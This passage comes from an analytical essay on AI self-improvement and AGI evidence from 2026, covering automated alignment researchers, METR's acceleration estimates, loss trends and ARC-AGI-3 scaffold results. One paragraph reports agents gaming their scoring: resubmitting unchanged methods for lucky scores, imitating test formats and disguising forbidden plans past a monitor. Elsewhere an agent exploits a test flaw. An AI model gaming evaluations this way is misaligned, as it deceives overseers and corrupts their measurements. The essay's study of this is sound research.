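Raising a model from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, calculated by multiplying the shares and taking the corresponding root. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.25, and a method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

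For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the behaviour in most simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the ten behaviours that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably included some luck.

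In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents may be as good as experienced researchers at choosing where to start, or the starting point may hardly matter when agents make so many attempts afterwards. The lack of variety in their methods favours the second explanation. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, taken from earlier research, and a wider range of ideas was not associated with better results.

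The alignment agents could try an idea and have a score within the hour, so they did not have to recognise a good one in advance. This helps explain why they succeeded even though models did poorly on the TASTE benchmark at predicting which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The agents' success is therefore strong evidence that models can improve a method using feedback, but much weaker evidence that they can judge one without it.

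Some agents tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, 26 of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In the other cases, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a resubmitted method that got a lucky score, reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

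The study also included a small step towards one generation of models improving the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The same type of audit had guided the search, so the 65% may overstate how well the early version behaved. The training aimed to improve behaviour, not research skill, so it was not recursive self-improvement.

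### How much the newer systems control

Liu and van der Schaar's finding needs some revision in light of the 2026 systems. Hyperagents do change how they improve, and they partly perform all three parts of metacognition. The alignment agents choose their methods and abandon those that fail. The tasks, scoring and language model in Hyperagents all stay fixed, however, so *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) overstates when it describes the system as "fully open-ended".

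| System | What changes | What judges the change | Whether gains carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tests | To other programming tests and languages, but unevenly |
| SEAL | The model's weights, through training data or settings it chooses | Questions or puzzles with known answers | To new passages and puzzles of the same kind, with some forgetting |
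| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the procedure for improving it | Known decisions and grades, programming tests and a robot simulator | From papers and robots to mathematics grading |
| Automated alignment researchers | Training methods for other models | Tests of behaviour, with checks for lost abilities | To unseen tests of the same behaviour and to larger models |

People chose the measure of success in every case. That doesn't rule out general intelligence, since students don't set their own exams either. But a scientist can notice that an experiment measures the wrong thing and design a better one. None of these systems could replace a poor test, and the agent that removed the markers exploited the flaw in its test instead.

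### Self-modification without general intelligence

Whether a model can modify itself depends largely on the access that engineers give it, so this ability alone is a poor sign of general intelligence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could rewrite its scaffold in the Darwin Gödel Machine but not in an ordinary conversation, although its weights were the same. A model with 1 billion weights can change its own weights by choosing between rotating and flipping a puzzle before its next round of training, but few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

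The range of things a system can judge and change is more informative. Hyperagents provide the best evidence of such breadth among these experiments, because their skill at improving agents was useful in a subject they had not worked on. But that subject came with expert grades, so software could score every attempt against them.

Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have no target if an unwanted behaviour were new or rare and had no test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in research that is hard for people to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result. A system that could find such errors without an existing test would be much better evidence of general intelligence than one that could rewrite more of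 its own code.

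## What AI laboratories report about AI improving AI

AI laboratories now use agents like these to help build their next models. In the 2023 LessWrong exchange, the sceptic expected a system with general intelligence to set off explosive growth. The questioner instead expected AI systems to get gradually better at research, helping people with some of the work and replacing them in the rest, so that progress would speed up over several years.

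The questioner guessed that a Dyson sphere would come 2 to 8 years after AI speeds up research, averaged over the relevant fields, by more than "doubling the speed of human labor would". A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its energy, and it stands here for vastly greater technology. The questioner thought that reasonable people could expect a gap of anywhere from 2 months to 20 years.

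The first event should come well before AI doubles the pace of progress. If every researcher worked twice as fast, progress would less than double, because it also depends on computing power and equipment.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

Scientific American reports that in October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". He added that this was not yet self-improving AI. A year later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

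The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

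METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

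In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the document that gave this estimate. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold.

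### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If each accounted for half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ + (3 × ½) = 2. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of past progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

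Better algorithms come from researchers' labour, *L*, and from computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra assumes that these are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C).

If *C* stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. The necessary speed-up also grows over time because, as Thorstad argued, ideas get harder to find. Cotra guesses that today's figure is about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

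The agreement between those two numbers is weak evidence for either. People tend to report larger gains from AI than researchers measure in experiments, and the figure of 10 depends on the formula. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the range of 4 to 9 would become roughly 3 to 5.

By the same formula, the questioner's first event comes early. Doubling labour multiplies the rate of discovery by about 1.4, which raises overall progress by only 20% to 30%. If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI research at Anthropic has already passed that point. But the questioner specified an average over the relevant fields, and a Dyson sphere would require enormous advances in manufacturing, robotics and spaceflight. METR measured only AI model development at one company.

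### How well OpenAI's models predict text

The other striking measurement comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text they have not seen. The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

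GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an avalanche of pre-training advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the later rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

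Chain-of-thought does not lower this loss, so the acceleration comes from better underlying networks, not from models reasoning for longer before they answer. However, the text comes from OpenAI's own code, and progress in predicting it may not match progress in other subjects.

Two straight lines fitted to the data will show a bend even if the real curve steepens smoothly, so the change in February 2026 is not evidence that one model crossed a threshold. Large falls in the loss also happened before AI could do much research. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the first line falls in more than three and a half years.

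### What the agents can do without help

Benchmarks and laboratory records give different impressions of how independently AI agents can work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

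The human baselines in such comparisons can be uncertain. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matches their poor results on the TASTE benchmark of research proposals.

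In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its figures from November are more modest. Without human help, agents working inside the company completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

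These accounts are compatible if much of an agent's success on long tasks depends on a person who defines the problem and steps in when something goes wrong. Such agents can greatly speed up a laboratory's work, but that speed then reflects the judgement of both people and models. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

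Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. For the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. These results are a good reason not to read a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to do three days of a researcher's job.

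### Separating the model's share from everything else

Better AI would speed up AI research even if no model ever suggested an improvement, because laboratories earn more as their models improve and can spend the money on chips and staff. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

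The agents also use a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day. People given the same computing power for experiments would also make some additional progress, so the model's contribution is only the progress beyond that.

New methods can have an equally large effect. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That is almost the same as the acceleration at Anthropic, and it happened long before AI agents could do much research. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the later doubling is relative to a period that mostly already had this faster pace. But the earlier acceleration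 shows that a good human idea can nearly double the pace without help from AI.

A laboratory could isolate the model's contribution by randomly assigning research projects to teams that use its newest model and teams that use last year's, with the same staff, computing budget and amount of human direction. It would then compare how much each team reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed loss. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they had the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent make every change.

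Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gains build on one another. If successive models made the same research 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast, the gains would be growing. If the figures were 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9, they would be levelling off. To measure how much human direction contributes, the laboratory could let the model choose the projects for some teams.

Such an experiment would be expensive, and researchers may refuse to give up the newest model. A small public contest already controls for some of these factors. Entrants try to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips of the same type. By April 2026, AI agents had received credit for four recent improvements. But an agent may have seen a similar idea in its training data, and a method that works on a small model may not help a large one.

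### How the two predictions stand

Many forecasters expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In November, the Q3.5 Timelines Update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast has the same weakness as the other evidence about causes.

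The record so far is consistent with the questioner's prediction. Models that can devise and judge strategies in a chain-of-thought have existed for some time, and progress has sped up over months without an overnight explosion. But the early part of an explosion could look the same. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, and Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The prediction would be wrong if vastly greater technology followed within a few months, or if AI kept improving for decades without producing it.

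A defender of the sharp threshold can answer that no model has crossed it yet. Models' failures on tasks that require judgement and their need for human direction support this answer. In 2023, however, the sceptic left open the possibility that AI would be of significant use in research only after reaching general intelligence. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already very useful in research there, so either that possibility is false or general intelligence has arrived without an explosion.

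The defender can also say that a model has crossed the threshold but that growth takes time, because experiments need chips and factories take years to build. This view is much harder to distinguish from that of the questioner, who also expects it to take years, partly because capital is important.

The clearest evidence against a sharp threshold would be if a model passed a test that the threshold's defenders had accepted in advance, and research then went no more than two or three times as fast as before for several years. Evidence for a sharp threshold would be if research suddenly sped up with a single new model while computing power, staff and human direction stayed the same. Researchers would still have to check whether the model's research skills had also jumped, because a slightly better model can produce far larger gains under the sum a / (1 − r).

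## Tests on tasks the model has not seen before

A model that can devise, judge and improve strategies should be able to handle a problem it has not learned to solve. On a familiar problem, it may only need to choose between methods it has already learned. Success on unfamiliar tasks is therefore better evidence of general intelligence.

The sceptic in the LessWrong discussion wanted to see whether a model could match an average beginner at a new board game. Researchers have since built two tests of this type. One gives models the rules of each game, and the other makes them discover the rules by playing.

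### Games written by a language model

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, a set of 126 two-player games invented by OpenAI's model o1. In one of them, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to a claimed one, and whoever makes the last move wins. A player can work out a winning strategy from the rules alone. The first player takes the middle square, then answers every move with its mirror image, and so always has a reply.

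o1 wrote rulebooks for 1,000 games and a program to run each one. Software discarded games that crashed or went on too long. For each remaining game, the researchers trained a small neural network by self-play, in which it controlled both sides for a million steps and learned from wins and losses. They saved four versions of the network along the way and made them play one another. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the loser as the language models' opponent. This was meant to ensure that a skilled player could win.

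Each language model played every game 30 times. Its prompt contained the rules, the current position and a list of allowed moves. The four ordinary models replied with only the number of a move, without any chain-of-thought, and won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their games. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 won 32.5% and o1 won 36.3%. The gap suggests that written reasoning helps in new games, but the reasoning models were also trained differently.

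Unlike human beginners, each opponent had practised a single game at length and simulated 100 ways the game might continue before every move. But it was the weaker of two versions, so it may have played some games badly. Without scores for people who have just read the rules, we can't tell whether 36% is better or worse than an average beginner would do. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

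### Finding out the rules by playing

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told how to submit a move and given the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". It has to work out the rest by playing.

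*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses the example of a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a certain colour and which must differ from it. A player might guess that every tile should match, make them all match, and find that the level doesn't end. The game provides outside feedback, but the player has to decide what to try and what the result means.

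The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall or bounce. Each game has several levels, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. If *h* is the median number among people who completed the level on their first try, and *a* is the agent's number, the score is

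(h / a)²,

with a small capped bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The total is therefore not the share of games won. An agent that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human median would score 63%.

momom2 objected on LessWrong (*momom2's Shortform*) that the scoring comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best people. Squaring does make steady progress look sudden. An agent that cuts its actions from three times the human number to the same number raises its score from 11% to 100%.

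The claim that people can solve all the games means only that at least two people completed each one, usually out of about ten. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. A score of 100% is therefore much better than an average person would get.

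### How much GPT-6 Astra gains from remembering

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and the company investigated why.

OpenAI found that the scaffold deleted the model's private chain-of-thought after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest text once the record passed 175,000 characters, which leaves room for only about 40 grids. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to a sixth. OpenAI estimated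 that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

ARC Prize made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September, using 55 games that are not public. Its standard scaffold lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, an adapter for OpenAI's own software, also preserves the private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

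| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One explanation for the gap is that the model uses its chain-of-thought as working memory. A model tracking a ball as five cups are swapped can read back the last position it wrote, but if someone erases that position, it must start again from the first swap. Similarly, a model playing a game may have worked out what three of the keys do and plan to test the fourth, but it loses that plan if the scaffold deletes the reasoning that contains it.

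In the bottom row, reasoning is set to none, so the model presumably has little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raises its score by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better record of the game rather than from preserved reasoning. The adapter changes both at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of either. Still, they suggest that remembering earlier discoveries matters more in these games than thinking for longer before each move.

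It is also odd that the model did better in the standard scaffold with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. But the model's best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

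This comes close to passing the sceptic's test, and in one way goes beyond it, because the model also had to discover the rules. But the games have no opponent, and people who solved one typically took about eight minutes. The sceptic asked for a game about as complex as chess, which requires much longer plans.

The model's notes show that it turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This closely resembles the process in the original argument. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the test with code as a measure of the model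 and its tools together.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits the 99.9% to the scaffold, which AI developers often call a harness. The article notes that many people compared this figure with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard scaffold. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

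A scaffold can contribute part of the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds while looking at only three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, a scaffold from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it. In such cases the score partly measures how well the researchers' ideas suit the game.

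The adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. It uses the same kind of memory that OpenAI gives its models in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), the adapter changes the scaffold Σ so that more of the temporary state X carries over from one move to the next.

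The standard scaffold is software too, so 62.7% is not the score of a bare model either. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly, but few people would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The 99.9% is therefore the better guide to whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The lower score is narrower but still relevant, because it measures how well the model judges what it will need to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold.

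Later models have the same gap. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with those Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | With its company's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard scaffold, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with an adapter, so even the ranking depends on which system the test is meant to measure.

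Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built agents on a small open model that runs on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. One version scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. But a person designed this procedure for ARC-AGI-3, so the agents did not have to devise it.

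### Longer and vaguer work

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games are more clearly defined and predictable than most work. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

The same model does worse on several tests that resemble a job. The AGI Society lists figures published by OpenAI, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an essay on what would count as AGI really arriving, describes Agents' Last Exam as complex professional work and AutomationBench as closer to real office procedures. It concludes that the model can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when a task is long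 and its goal is vague.

The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The tests differ in length, software and subject as well as in vagueness, and any of these differences could explain a low score. The percentages are also hard to compare, because 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is tied to human performance, whereas 41.4% on AutomationBench could be higher or lower than an office worker's score.

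The model's reliability is a clearer weakness. GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 Is Already So Strong, So Why Won't We Call It AGI?", 2026).

Some drop is inevitable, since a longer task offers more chances to fail. If the model's risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would imply an 80% chance of completing a task of almost 4 hours. The reported figure is less than a third of that, probably because the model fails at some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones. This unevenness counts against the breadth that general intelligence requires, though people are uneven too.

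Huxiu also describes an OpenAI demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Recognising that a task is missing a crucial fact is a useful form of self-evaluation, and vague tasks often require it. But OpenAI chose the example, and one demonstration cannot show how often the model asks when it should.

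The article adds that the shorthand GPT-6 Astra invents for a game disappears when the game ends unless something saves it, like anything else a model works out in its text.

### How new a new task is

A model may do well on an unfamiliar game because its training included many similar ones. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes that training of this sort, deliberate or not, weakened its two earlier tests, in which a model must find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers and correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, without being told what the numbers stood for.

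The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder, but developers can still train models on other games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's sudden improvement, which Anthropic had not explained.

ARC Prize checked that its games differed from one another by asking whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This standard is quite lenient. If the shortest solution to each game is 200 lines long, a program that solves both cannot be shorter than 200 lines, so it meets the standard only if a solution to one game also solves the other. Two games whose solutions shared 150 of their 200 lines would need a joint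 program of 250 lines and would count as different.

Verma and colleagues compared the games with one another using a tool for detecting copied code. The typical game's closest match had a similarity score of 0.41, compared with 0.72 for known examples of plagiarism. But games with different code can have the same strategy, and a game that differs from the rest of the set can still match one that already exists. Isolation, for example, is equivalent to Dawson's chess, which mathematicians have studied for decades. When the researchers had GPT-4o write the games instead of o1, only ten passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe.

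A recent task can still resemble material in a model's training data. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data could have included a great deal about the first game.

People also bring experience to new games, so the same doubt applies to them. *ARC-AGI-3* states that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a subject, but the benchmark's design makes this claim hard to test. The games assume knowledge of objects and space that nearly every adult has, and ARC Prize revised or removed any game that too few people could solve. The remaining games are therefore fairly close to human experience.

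A person may have played a few hundred games, while a developer can train a model on millions. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not include this practice, because it counts only actions taken in the new game. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. If earlier practice counts towards efficiency, a high score is not enough to meet that definition. But the claim that a model has general intelligence if it can judge and improve its own reasoning does not depend on how the model acquired the ability. If a model learned through heavy training how to discover rules it has never met, it still has that ability.

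Researchers could measure how far the method extends. Verma and colleagues suggest comparing models' performance on games that differ in novelty. A developer could go further by training a model without one type of game, such as every game with moving opponents, and then testing it on that type. If the model needed only slightly more actions than a fully trained one, its method would apply well beyond what it had practised. If it could not finish the games, it had probably been combining familiar routines. Outsiders cannot easily run this experiment because they do not know what the training data contained.

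## How definitions and experts place the threshold

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games did not settle whether it is an AGI, partly because researchers define the term differently. Each definition sets which abilities count, how much each one counts and what score is enough, so a model can qualify under one and fail under another. The definitions also differ in how much they depend on a model's ability to judge and improve its own reasoning.

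The term "artificial general intelligence" once implied something close to the ability to judge and improve one's own reasoning. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as a book title in 2001. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the book described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Most later definitions leave out self-understanding.

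### Valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most "economically valuable work". Self-evaluation isn't part of this definition. By its standard, an accountant who never rereads a spreadsheet but makes no mistakes does as well as one who makes mistakes and corrects them. Self-evaluation still matters indirectly, because a system that works alone for weeks has nobody else to notice its errors. Huxiu gives the example of an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

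In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind see two advantages in OpenAI's definition. It concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it, and economic value offers a possible measure. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. Economic value would also understate a system's ability if laws or customs prevented it from doing a job it could do.

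A threshold based on valuable work can also move while the system stays the same. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI made programming cheap, for example, programming would become a smaller share of valuable work, and a model that excelled at it would be further from the threshold.

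### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so self-evaluation counts when it speeds up learning. According to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore, build a model of its surroundings, set goals, and carry out a plan, correcting it as new information appears. A player who spots a wrong guess after 3 moves instead of 30 gets a better score because it uses fewer moves. The score covers only the game in progress, so an improvement that lasts beyond that game doesn't raise it further.

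When the best models still scored below 1%, Chollet told Semafor that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The rise came within months, so by his standard it was real progress, but he had not said that a high score would mean AGI had arrived.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for measuring how fast a system adapts. It argues that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything people do, and that testers who measure performance would need an ever-growing list of tasks. Testers who measure adaptation don't have to cover every skill, but they still have to choose which new skills to test, and a system may adapt quickly to games and slowly to nursing.

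### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris and colleagues separate how well a system does tasks (performance) from how many kinds of task it can do (generality), and they divide performance into levels. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, while a "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" begins at the 90th percentile, and there are higher levels above it. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI and thought that no public system was a Competent AGI.

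"Levels of AGI" calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, "key prerequisites" for generality. It gives self-evaluation more weight than OpenAI's charter does, though its examples are broader than rereading a chain-of-thought. A model could be excellent at correcting its algebra and still never ask for help when it should. The paper also suggests that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress to the next level.

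The framework divides performance into several levels but generality into only two, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

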